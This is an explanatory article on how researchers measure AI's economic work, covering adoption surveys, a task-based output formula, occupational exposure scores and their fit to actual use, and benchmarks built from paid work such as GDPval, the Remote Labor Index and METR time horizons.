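# How to measure whether AI is doing economically meaningful work

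## What counts as AI doing economically meaningful work?

Researchers, statistical agencies and AI companies use several methods to estimate how much paid work artificial intelligence does and how that affects the economy. Some of them score occupations by how much of the work an AI system could do. Others survey workers and firms, classify the requests people send to AI products, run experiments in which some people work with AI and others without it, or search official statistics for changes in jobs and output. Most of these efforts now concern generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, code or images in response to prompts.

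Measures of AI use in 2026 gave very different results. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of US Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of US businesses using AI at 24.6% in the survey period that ended on 4 October. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that 45% of US workers said in May that they used generative AI for their jobs. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, by contrast, AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own towards a goal) were working six times as many hours as employees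 by August, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026).

Part of the spread comes from the unit each survey counts. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three US surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right. The share of workers at adopting firms is higher than the share of firms that adopt because large firms employ most workers and adopt more often. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ about 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees account for 56%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used Census data to early October 2026 to calculate adoption rates of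 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21% to 24% for the size classes below 50.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose from 10% to 17%. A "yes" can also reflect very little use. In Allen's comparison, only 12% of workers had used generative AI daily in the week before the survey, and the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

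### From capability to economic effect

Much of the disagreement between measures would remain even if surveys were perfectly harmonised, because the measures concern different points in a sequence. First, an AI system must be able to do a task. Then somebody must use it for that task, either by handing the task over or by doing it with AI's help. This use may save time. The saved time, or whatever the AI produced, must then yield something that somebody values. Only then can total output change, or the number of people firms employ to produce it.

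| Step | Measures that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do the task | Exposure scores, which predict how far AI could affect a task or occupation; tests built from paid work | Whether anyone uses AI for it |
| Someone uses AI for it | Surveys of workers and firms; usage records, the conversations and automated requests that an AI company stores and classifies by kind of work | How much of the task the AI does |
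| The person hands the task over | Usage records sorted by how much the person contributes; agents' working hours | Whether the result was any use |
| People save time | Workers' own estimates; randomised experiments | What they do with the time |
| The work yields something of value | Experiments that score the amount and quality of output; firms' sales and production records | Whether the wider economy gains |
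| Output or employment changes | Official statistics and payroll data | Whether AI caused the change |

A high figure at one step does not guarantee a high figure at the next. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared three figures across occupations: the share of tasks that a language model could in theory do, the share that users said AI could already do entirely on its own, and the share that Anthropic observed people doing with Claude. The theoretical figure was generally the highest and the observed one the lowest. The exact gaps may not hold for the whole workforce, because about 30% of the users surveyed had computing jobs, compared with 4% of US employees.

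The six-to-one ratio at Anthropic belongs in the third row of the table. It counts machine hours, and much of the agents' output competes for the same people's attention. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The same study reports increases further along the sequence, in code per person, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed. Those increases are better evidence of economic effect than the agents' hours.

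Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that official statistics reveal a transformation only after long lags, because the categories need updating first. They use the steam engine as an analogy. If statisticians of the time had kept tables of what industries bought from and sold to one another, the tables would have shown more engines going in and more cotton coming out, but nobody could have seen the factory system without also counting factories and urban textile workers.

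### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

Most of this research divides jobs into tasks, such as preparing a research report, because a new technology seldom takes over a whole occupation at once. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, gives the example of a nurse for whom AI automates some tasks, augments others, leaves some unchanged and creates new ones. The division also matters for wages, because earlier research on technological change found that tasks a technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value.

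The usual inventory of tasks is O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the work that makes them up. It lists tasks specific to each occupation, with a score for each task's importance to the job, and work activities that different occupations can share. The 2,040 detailed activities, such as "Prepare research reports" or "Design websites or web applications", are grouped into 332 intermediate activities, then 37 broader ones, then 9. Researchers commonly call the entries at all these levels "tasks", so two studies of "task-level" AI use may differ considerably in their level of detail.

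AI adoption looks higher when measured by occupation than by task. The adoption rate is the share of workers in an occupation, or doing a task, who use AI for it. In survey data from Bick and colleagues, this rate exceeds 70% in roughly 15% of occupations but in no detailed task. A software developer who uses AI for one part of the job counts as an adopter in the occupation figure, and the occupations with heavy use are those with several tasks of fairly high adoption. Bick and colleagues call adoption so far "widespread but shallow".

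Many O\*NET entries also combine an activity with its purpose. For an economics professor, one of the top ten entries is "Research topics in area of expertise", which covers brainstorming, building models, cleaning data and coordinating with coauthors. If the professor asks an AI to analyse data, someone who sees only that request can easily file it under a data-analysis entry that belongs to other occupations.

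### Augmentation, automation, delegation and the counterfactual

In studies of usage records, augmentation means that a person works back and forth with the AI, and automation means that the AI carries out a task with little human input. Anthropic describes these as collaborating with Claude and delegating to it. Its classifier counts a conversation as automated if it is either directive, such as "translate this document", or a feedback loop, such as when a user asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual version.

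Both terms describe a conversation. They don't indicate whether a job has disappeared, although "automation" implies that in everyday speech and in much of economics. A translator who pastes in a document and checks the result has automated a task in the conversational sense and may be busier than before. "Delegation" is a more useful word for the broader idea of handing a task to AI to complete, with the person at most setting the goal and checking the result.

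None of these categories is enough to determine whether the work was worth anything, because that also depends on what would have happened without AI (the counterfactual), including whether anyone would have done the work at all. Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for a chart that would have taken her an hour to make. The usage record would look the same either way, but she has saved most of an hour only if she would otherwise have made the chart herself. If she wouldn't have made it, the gain is whatever the chart is worth to somebody, which could be a great deal or nothing.

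A counterfactual is just as necessary for whole occupations. Goldschlag gives the example of an occupation that scores high on AI exposure and then loses jobs. AI could explain the loss, but so could the spread of working from home if it happened in the same occupations. He argues that asking firms directly works tolerably well early on but less well over time, because a firm that has used AI for years and made other investments around it can no longer separate the effects of AI from those of the other investments.

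A reasonable standard, then, is that AI does economically meaningful work to the extent that people end up with more or better goods and services, or the same ones for less effort, than they would have without it. The earlier steps in the sequence are evidence about that difference, though some are much weaker than others.

### An accounting formula

Bick and colleagues offer a simple way to connect the steps. Suppose that before generative AI every unit of work, on any task, yields one unit of output. Each task has a share ω of all the work in the economy, and since the shares add up to 1, total output is also 1. AI then arrives. Of the workers who do task *t*, a fraction *a* adopt it, and their productivity on that task rises by a proportion *g*. Average output on the task goes from 1 to 1 + *ag*. Weight each task by its share, subtract the original total, and what remains is

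ΔY/Y = Σₜ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

The proportional gain in output is the sum, over all tasks, of each task's share of work times its adoption rate times the productivity gain among adopters.

Take an imaginary economy with three tasks.

| Task | Share of all work | Adoption rate | Gain among adopters | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving people in person | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Writing and correspondence | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.6% |
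| Data analysis | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 6.7% |

Data analysis has the highest adoption and the largest gain, but it contributes less than writing to the total gain from AI because it is a small part of the economy. In-person service makes up most of the economy but contributes almost nothing to that total.

An observer who knew only one of the three factors would badly misjudge the gain. Somebody with good estimates of *g* who assumed that everyone would use AI wherever it helped would predict a gain of 20%, three times the true figure. Somebody with a good survey would know that AI assists 23% of work in this economy, but the gain could be 2.3% if AI makes adopters 10% more productive at everything, or 11.5% if it makes them 50% more productive. Knowing the averages of both factors isn't enough either. Multiplying the average adoption of 23% by the average potential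 gain of 20% gives 4.6%, which is too low because people in this example use AI most where it helps most.

Usage records show how AI use divides among tasks, but not how much output AI adds. If every task takes the same number of conversations, the split here would be 26% for in-person service, 52% for writing and 22% for data analysis. If the adoption rate in every task halved, the split would stay the same but the gain in output would fall by half. Bick and colleagues show that getting from shares of conversations to output requires multiplying by the economy-wide adoption rate, which an AI company can't calculate from its usage records alone because they leave out people who never use its product. The split also depends on the number of conversations per task. If each piece of writing took five conversations and everything else took one, writing would fill about 85% of the records with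 no change in who used AI or how much they gained.

The formula comes from a deliberately stylised model that rests on strong assumptions. The model treats adoption and gains as the same for everyone who does a given task, whatever their occupation. It also holds the shares of work fixed, so nobody moves to other tasks and no new tasks appear. The shares are hard to measure, because the survey behind the estimates records whether workers do a task, not how long they spend on it. An activity that takes an hour a week can therefore weigh as much as one that takes three days. To estimate *g*, researchers have to rely on workers' reports of time saved, experiments on selected tasks, or exposure scores.

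The assumption that affects the result most is that output is a simple sum, so progress on one task adds value whatever happens to the others. If every product instead needs all three tasks in fixed proportions, and workers cannot switch between tasks, total output can rise by only 1%, the average productivity gain in in-person service, however fast the analysts get. If workers can switch freely, the gain is about 6.2%. The size of the effect can therefore depend mostly on how easily a firm reassigns its staff. This fits with Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces, which a formula with a fixed list of tasks leaves out.

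It has no term for employment either. A gain of 6.7% could mean that the same people produce 6.7% more, or that firms sell as much as before with about 6.3% less labour. Which happens depends on demand and on firms' hiring choices.

The formula is useful for forecasting when all three factors can change over time. Bick and colleagues suppose that a worker adopts AI for a task when the gain exceeds a personal threshold, which might reflect unfamiliarity with the tools or rules about confidential data. The adoption rate is then the share of workers whose threshold is below the gain. Better models therefore raise both the gain for existing users and the share of workers who use AI. Suppose that in the three-task economy a new model raised the gain in in-person service from 0.1 to 0.3, and adoption there rose from 0.1 to 0.4 as a result. That task's contribution would rise from 0.6% to 7.2%,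 and the total gain would double to 13.3%, with no change in writing or data analysis.

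## How well do exposure scores predict where AI is used?

The gain among adopters, the last factor in the formula, is hard to observe directly, so researchers often use exposure scores instead. They produce these scores by comparing descriptions of work with descriptions of what AI can do. Because this requires no data on AI use, scores covered the whole US workforce within months of ChatGPT's release, when such data barely existed. By 2026, surveys had collected enough data to check whether people use AI most in the jobs and tasks with the highest scores.

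### How the main scores work

Four scores come up often in this research, each built in a different way. *Labour saving automation and occupational exposure* (2023) describes the economist Michael Webb's 2020 score as based on verb-noun pairs that occur both in the titles of AI patents and in O\*NET's tasks. If many AI patents concern detecting cracks, for example, an occupation whose tasks include detecting cracks gets a high score.

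Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based their 2021 score on O\*NET's records of how much each occupation depends on abilities such as oral comprehension or manual dexterity. They linked these abilities to a dataset on AI progress from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities that AI systems have already demonstrated. A 2018 score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rates work activities by their suitability for machine learning, the family of techniques that includes language models.

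The most influential score asks about time. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, went through 19,265 O\*NET tasks and 2,087 detailed activities. For each one, human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. The answer puts the task in one of four classes:

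- E0: no saving of that size.
- E1: the language model alone could halve the time.
- E2: halving the time would take additional software on top of the model.
- E3: halving the time would require the model to handle images.

Three versions of the score, called alpha, beta and zeta, differ in how much weight they give to tasks that need more than the model alone. In all three, an E1 task counts as 1 and an E0 task counts as 0. Tasks in the other two classes count as 0 in alpha, 0.5 in beta and 1 in zeta.

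Take a simplified receptionist with five tasks. The classes below are illustrative, though a rater who followed the rubric could plausibly arrive at them.

| Task | Class | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet visitors and direct them | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take payments at the desk | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft routine letters and emails | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and route phone calls | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
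| Book appointments in the office calendar | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A zeta of 0.6 means that AI with suitable software could halve the time for three of the five tasks. It is not the probability that the job will disappear, the share of receptionists who will use AI, or a share of working time. If greeting visitors took half the day and each of the other tasks an eighth, weighting the tasks by time would give a zeta of 0.375 and a beta of 0.25. Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by whether O\*NET lists them as core or supplemental to the occupation. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) weighted them by estimates of the time each takes in *Who Counts as Exposed?*.

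The threshold is also high. Halving the time for a task doubles output per hour, which is a gain of 1 in the formula. If a tool cut the time by 40%, output per hour would rise by two-thirds and workers might well use the tool, but the task would still score zero.

Exposure estimates depend heavily on how much weight researchers give to additional software. Using human ratings, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to language models' existing text and code abilities alone. The share rose to as much as 49% when they included other generative models and software that developers might build around the models.

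### The 2026 test against US adoption

Bick and colleagues compared six exposure scores with the share of workers in each occupation who said in their US survey that they use generative AI for work. They also compared the three Eloundou scores with adoption by task, using O\*NET's intermediate activities.

| Score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|
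| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 0.6% | |
| Eloundou alpha | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Webb | 23% | |
| Eloundou beta | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou zeta | 50% | 44% |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 53% | |

A score that explained 100% of the variation would predict each occupation's adoption rate exactly, while one that explained 0% would do no better than guessing the average every time. In their introduction, Bick and colleagues say the scores explain 5% to 53% of the variation across occupations. That range rounds alpha's 4.5% up to 5% and omits the Brynjolfsson score. Across all six scores, the range is from under 1% to 53%.

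The test concerns only the pattern of use, so a good result doesn't mean that a score predicts how much AI people use overall.

Zeta's large lead over alpha suggests that workers now use AI for many tasks that would have needed extra software in early 2023. The Brynjolfsson score is several years older than the others and concerns machine learning in general, which may explain its poor result. Age can't be the whole explanation, because the Felten score also predates ChatGPT and did best.

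Among individual workers, zeta explains about 8% of the variation in who uses AI at work, and the Felten score about 9%. These figures can be much lower than the 50% across occupations because a score that is the same for everyone in an occupation can't distinguish between two people with the same job. Even knowing a worker's exact occupation explains only 17.6% of the variation, so zeta captures slightly less than half of what any occupational score could. Zeta is a fair guide to whether accountants use AI more than plumbers do, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular accountant uses it.

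Exposure scores predict even less well whether a given worker uses AI for a given task. Zeta explains 2.8% of that variation, while knowing which task it is explains 10.7% and knowing the worker's occupation explains 11.1%. When Bick and colleagues accounted for differences between individuals as well as tasks, they could explain 44%. Some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for few, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference.

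### Telling desk work from physical work

Much of the scores' success may come from separating desk work from manual work, which is fairly easy to do. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents a newer index of whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Across occupations, the index's correlation with beta is about 0.91 to 0.92, depending on which model does the rating. Both measures rate physical work as beyond AI, and the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the tasks that the newer index treats as physically infeasible are removed from both.

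Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores*, similarly finds that the Felten and Eloundou scores mostly reflect how much thinking a job involves. Webb's patent score is almost uncorrelated with both, but it explained less than half as much of US adoption as either zeta or the Felten score.

Mouchel and colleagues tested the Eloundou scores against Anthropic's records of Claude use and found similar results. In a random pair of tasks, one with recorded use and one without, the task with recorded use has the higher beta about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks with a beta of at least 0.5, the figure is 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even the 77% overstates how well beta predicts use, because Anthropic's measure sets use to zero for any task that the Eloundou scores class as E0. Beta therefore helps to rule out tasks where people are unlikely to use AI,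 but it is almost no help in ranking the rest.

### Receptionists, chief executives and other misses

To find the largest errors, Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data on zeta and adoption and compared each occupation with it. "Predicted" adoption below therefore means the typical rate in 2025 and 2026 for occupations with the same zeta score, not a forecast by Eloundou and colleagues.

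| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Information security analysts | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
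| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

Receptionists and chief executives have nearly the same predicted rate of AI use, but chief executives are more than ten times as likely to use it. Most of the occupations with much less use than predicted are clerical or administrative. The occupations with much more use than predicted are a mixed group, which includes computer repairers and network administrators as well as the ones in the table.

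Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential data, compliance rules and fear of liability may keep AI out of work that it could speed up. The medical tasks fit this explanation. Of workers who prescribe treatments or devices, 4.9% use AI for it, compared with a predicted 25.5%. Ordering medical tests and researching legal precedents both have a predicted rate of 27.8%, but the actual rates are 14.3% for ordering tests and 50.1% for legal research. In other cases, they suggest, an employer may have to buy equipment, make its internal data available or reorganise the work before it can use AI.

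Other reasons concern the worker. Clerical staff may have fewer of the technical skills that make AI useful, or less to gain from producing more. Chief executives, teachers and security analysts have more say over how they work, so they can try a new tool without asking permission and keep the benefit if it helps.

These explanations are plausible, but the US survey didn't measure liability, skills or autonomy, so it can't show how much each matters. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) provides the best support for the role of autonomy. It covers 35 European countries, where the share of workers who had adopted generative AI ranged from under 3% to 25%. Exposure strongly predicted use, and use rose more steeply with exposure among workers with more skills, more abstract tasks and more influence over how their organisation runs, and in countries with more digitalisation and workplace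 training.

Some of the misses may also be due to sampling error. The comparison includes any occupation with at least 20 responses. With only 20, an adoption rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about ±21 percentage points, and the largest gaps among hundreds of occupations will tend to come from samples where chance made the rate unusually high or low. The 60.7% for construction equipment operators needs to be confirmed in a larger sample before anyone tries to explain it.

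The figure for receptionists may also understate how much AI is used for their tasks. If a clinic installs an AI system to answer the phone, its receptionist may truthfully report that she doesn't use it. The survey would also miss any receptionist whom the clinic no longer employs. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because workers may not notice AI inside other software. The undercount could be particularly large in jobs where an employer can have AI do the work without involving the employee, such as customer service.

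### Whether AI is worth using

German data suggest that exposure scores, which measure technical feasibility, leave out much of what determines adoption. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared prominent exposure scores with a representative survey of German employees and found that the scores were only weakly related to AI use. Exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in use across occupations, while the paper's own index explained almost 60%.

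The index is based on comparative advantage, or how AI compares with the particular worker who would otherwise do the task. Suppose software could handle all of an office's phone calls, but licences, set-up and checking would cost €25,000 a year. If the receptionist is paid €15,000 a year for the time spent on calls, the office has no reason to buy the software. A firm with twenty times as many calls might buy it. Lindenlaub and colleagues estimate workers' productivity relative to their pay, use exposure scores to represent AI's productivity, and infer the cost of using AI for each task from the pattern of adoption.

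The 60% is less impressive than it looks because the costs in the last step come from adoption data, so part of the index's advantage comes from information about the outcome it explains. A fairer comparison would estimate the costs from one year's data and predict adoption in a later year. The survey dates from 2024, and the gap between 14% in Germany and 50% for zeta in the US may reflect differences in country, date, survey questions or score. Even so, the two approaches give substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

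### Who does the rating

The Eloundou scores used in most studies are GPT-4's ratings from 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes them as a measure of what a language model of early 2023 could feasibly do with a US list of tasks, and warns that researchers have applied them to later years and other countries, sometimes without mentioning those limits. The scores could be updated with a newer model, but the results depend on which model is used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models rate the same tasks with the same rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement fell as low as 57%.

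Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the study used ratings from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 alongside the original GPT-4 ratings, and that exposure ranged from 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. Yin's own opinion piece, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), describes these figures as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. The university's description fits the study's abstract better, because the abstract refers to mean exposure.

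AI models give some occupations very different exposure ratings. GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. On average, GPT-5's ratings were about twice as high as GPT-4's. Some of the increase is probably real progress, since newer models can do more and were trained on more information about what AI can do. But progress can't explain why Gemini 2.5, which is also newer than GPT-4, gave the lowest ratings of all. The models seem to interpret the question differently. Claude rated AI as highly capable of managing and supervising people, so it gave chief executives and factory supervisors very high exposure ratings, whereas Gemini gave them very low ones.

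Ratings from newer models don't necessarily predict current use better. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4's ratings, the oldest, match measured use most closely, and suggests that newer models may be rating what AI will soon be able to do. The choice of model can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect on local employment. Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models, and they question whether a language model should assess its own reach at all.

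### Design choices and the count of exposed workers

Even with a single rater, the number of exposed workers depends on how much credit is given to tasks that need extra software or image handling. Mouchel and colleagues used GPT-4's original ratings to count the US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million if those tasks get no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit.

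They call this weight a normative choice that no data can settle, which is true of what "exposed" ought to mean. Data can still help choose the weight that best predicts use, but the results so far conflict. Full credit best fits adoption in the US survey, while half credit best fits Claude use by occupation. For the original ratings, the correlation with Claude use is 0.64 with half credit, 0.58 with full credit and 0.51 with none. The best weight should also change over time, as developers build the software these tasks need.

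Mouchel and colleagues also built their own exposure index by having seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. The models followed a 2026 rubric that assumes an AI agent can browse the web and use ordinary office software. In one version, each model also received news and research passages about the task and facts about the workplace. It also had to break the task into steps and identify the one that takes up most of the time, so that a task wouldn't count as exposed just because AI could help with a short step.

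Compared with GPT-4 in 2023, most of these models put more tasks in the class that AI can speed up without extra software. They put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes where additional software or image handling would halve the time, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4. After a further adjustment to match Claude use, exposure scores fell from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters and from 0.48 to 0.05 for general paediatricians, but rose from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals.

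Adding the extra context alone cut the number of workers above the 0.5 line from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, with the same seven models, the same class definitions and no adjustment to Claude use. The context lowered the scores but did not consistently improve their ranking of tasks. A headline such as "30% of workers are highly exposed" therefore means little without the rubric, the rater and the weight.

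### Potential and actual use

A reasonable defence of exposure scores against all these comparisons with adoption is that the scores measure potential. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, without separating helping workers from replacing them, and said that they made no predictions about the timing of adoption. On this view, a rate of 7.6% among receptionists shows only that most offices haven't installed the relevant software or allowed staff to use it. Low use is weak evidence against a high score, because a tool can be capable for years before most people who could benefit from it start using it.

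But this defence makes the scores less useful for forecasting. If a high score is compatible with any amount of use at any date, nobody can use it to predict when disruption will arrive, and errors in the score would be hard to detect. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* argues that nobody can yet know whether current estimates are correct, because there is no evidence to compare them with. However, several kinds of evidence could count against a score before the final effects on jobs are known.

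The most direct way to test the scores is to draw a random sample of tasks from class E1, have people do them with and without AI, and check whether AI cuts the time by half at equal quality. The sample needs to be random because experimenters tend to pick tasks that suit AI. If AI didn't halve the time on most of the tasks, the scores would be wrong about AI's potential, regardless of how widely it had been adopted.

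High use of AI for tasks with low scores is also more informative than low use for tasks with high scores, since people rarely keep using a tool that doesn't help them. In the US survey, 45.5% of workers who obtain formal documentation or authorisation use AI for it, against a prediction of 9.3%. This gap doesn't refute the score by itself, because a worker may be happy to save 20% of the time, but it suggests that requiring a 50% saving misses a good deal of useful assistance. Mouchel and colleagues found the same problem in their own index, which put 23.6% of the tasks with recorded Claude use in its lowest class. Most of those tasks involve some drafting or documentation within work that is mainly about something else.

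Researchers can also test the explanations for low use. If privacy rules keep receptionists from using AI, receptionists whose employers provide an approved and secure system should use it far more than other receptionists. If they don't use it more, the more likely explanation is that AI helps less with the job than the score implies.

Finally, occupations with high scores and low use should catch up over time. So far, the US data show little sign of change in which occupations use AI most. Adoption rates by occupation in November 2025 had a correlation of 0.82 with those three months earlier and 0.80 with those six months later. But nine months is a short period, and a better test would fix the predictions in advance. If the higher ratings from GPT-5 and Claude predict future use, they should match the pattern of use in 2028 better than GPT-4's ratings do and identify the occupations where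 use has grown fastest since 2026.

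## What do tests built from paid work tell us?

Exposure scores depend on somebody's judgement of what AI could do. A more direct approach is to give an AI system professional work and grade the result. Researchers have built several such tests since 2025, with very different results. The best AI systems match or beat experts in about three out of four comparisons on one test, but the best system fails more than five out of six projects on another.

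### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenAI's test of the same name. OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations within them whose work is mostly digital, including lawyers, mechanical engineers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into tasks, each with a request and a finished piece of work by a human. The test has 1,320 tasks, an average of 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

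An expert in the same occupation then compares the AI's deliverable with the human one, without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. At the launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5 (TechRadar, *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*). By that December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). In updated results from 2026, the top model scored roughly 74%.

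The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from complete freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 self-contained projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another has recorded a voiceover for a tree-care company and needs a 60-second animated advertisement to go with it. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the Upwork marketplace and took them a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

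Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first results, from October 2025, Manus had the highest score at 2.5% (6 of 240 projects), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% and GPT-5 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. By July 2026, the highest score was Claude Fable 5's 15.8% (38 of 240), while Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

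Some of this increase may come from the Center for AI Safety's improvements to the set-up rather than from better models. In the July tests, each agent had a desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised each draft, and the first agent kept revising until the second approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use, and $50 for the other two models.

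### Why the first results were so far apart

GPT-5 took both tests in the autumn of 2025, so the gap between the first results can't be due to the choice of models. Part of the gap comes from how the tests are scored. An AI whose work was indistinguishable from the expert's would score at least 50% on GDPval, and exactly 50% if graders never declared a tie. On the RLI, a client would presumably accept a second competent freelancer's work most of the time, so human-level performance probably means a score well above 50%. A GDPval score of 47.6% was close to parity, then, while an RLI score of 2.5% was far below it. A flawed deliverable can also win on GDPval if the grader likes the expert's version even less.

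The kind of work matters too. Many RLI projects involve 3D design, video or audio, and the agent has to operate graphical software. The Center for AI Safety considers this one of the weakest skills of current agents. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it submitted, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

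Project length is a less convincing explanation. On the RLI, agents do no worse on projects that took the professionals longer, and may do slightly better. They fail at some work that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours.

Automated grading can change the results as well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% that human evaluators gave it. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track relative progress, but it overstated how much of the work was acceptable. AI judges struggle with the same software as the agents they grade. To notice the fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it.

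A newer test called GDPx shows how much a score depends on which tasks are selected. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their 206 tasks come from 11 fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% when they released the test on 1 November 2026. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%, although safety filters stopped it from completing some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. None of these percentages is an estimate of how much of the economy's work AI can do. Changes in a test's score are more informative than the score itself, provided the grading and set-up stay the same.

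### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability in units of human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

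P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. For an imaginary model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the curve gives these values:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
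| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's horizon at 80% reliability is 30 minutes, a quarter of the usual figure. An employer who needs dependable work would care more about the shorter horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks and isn't even for each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

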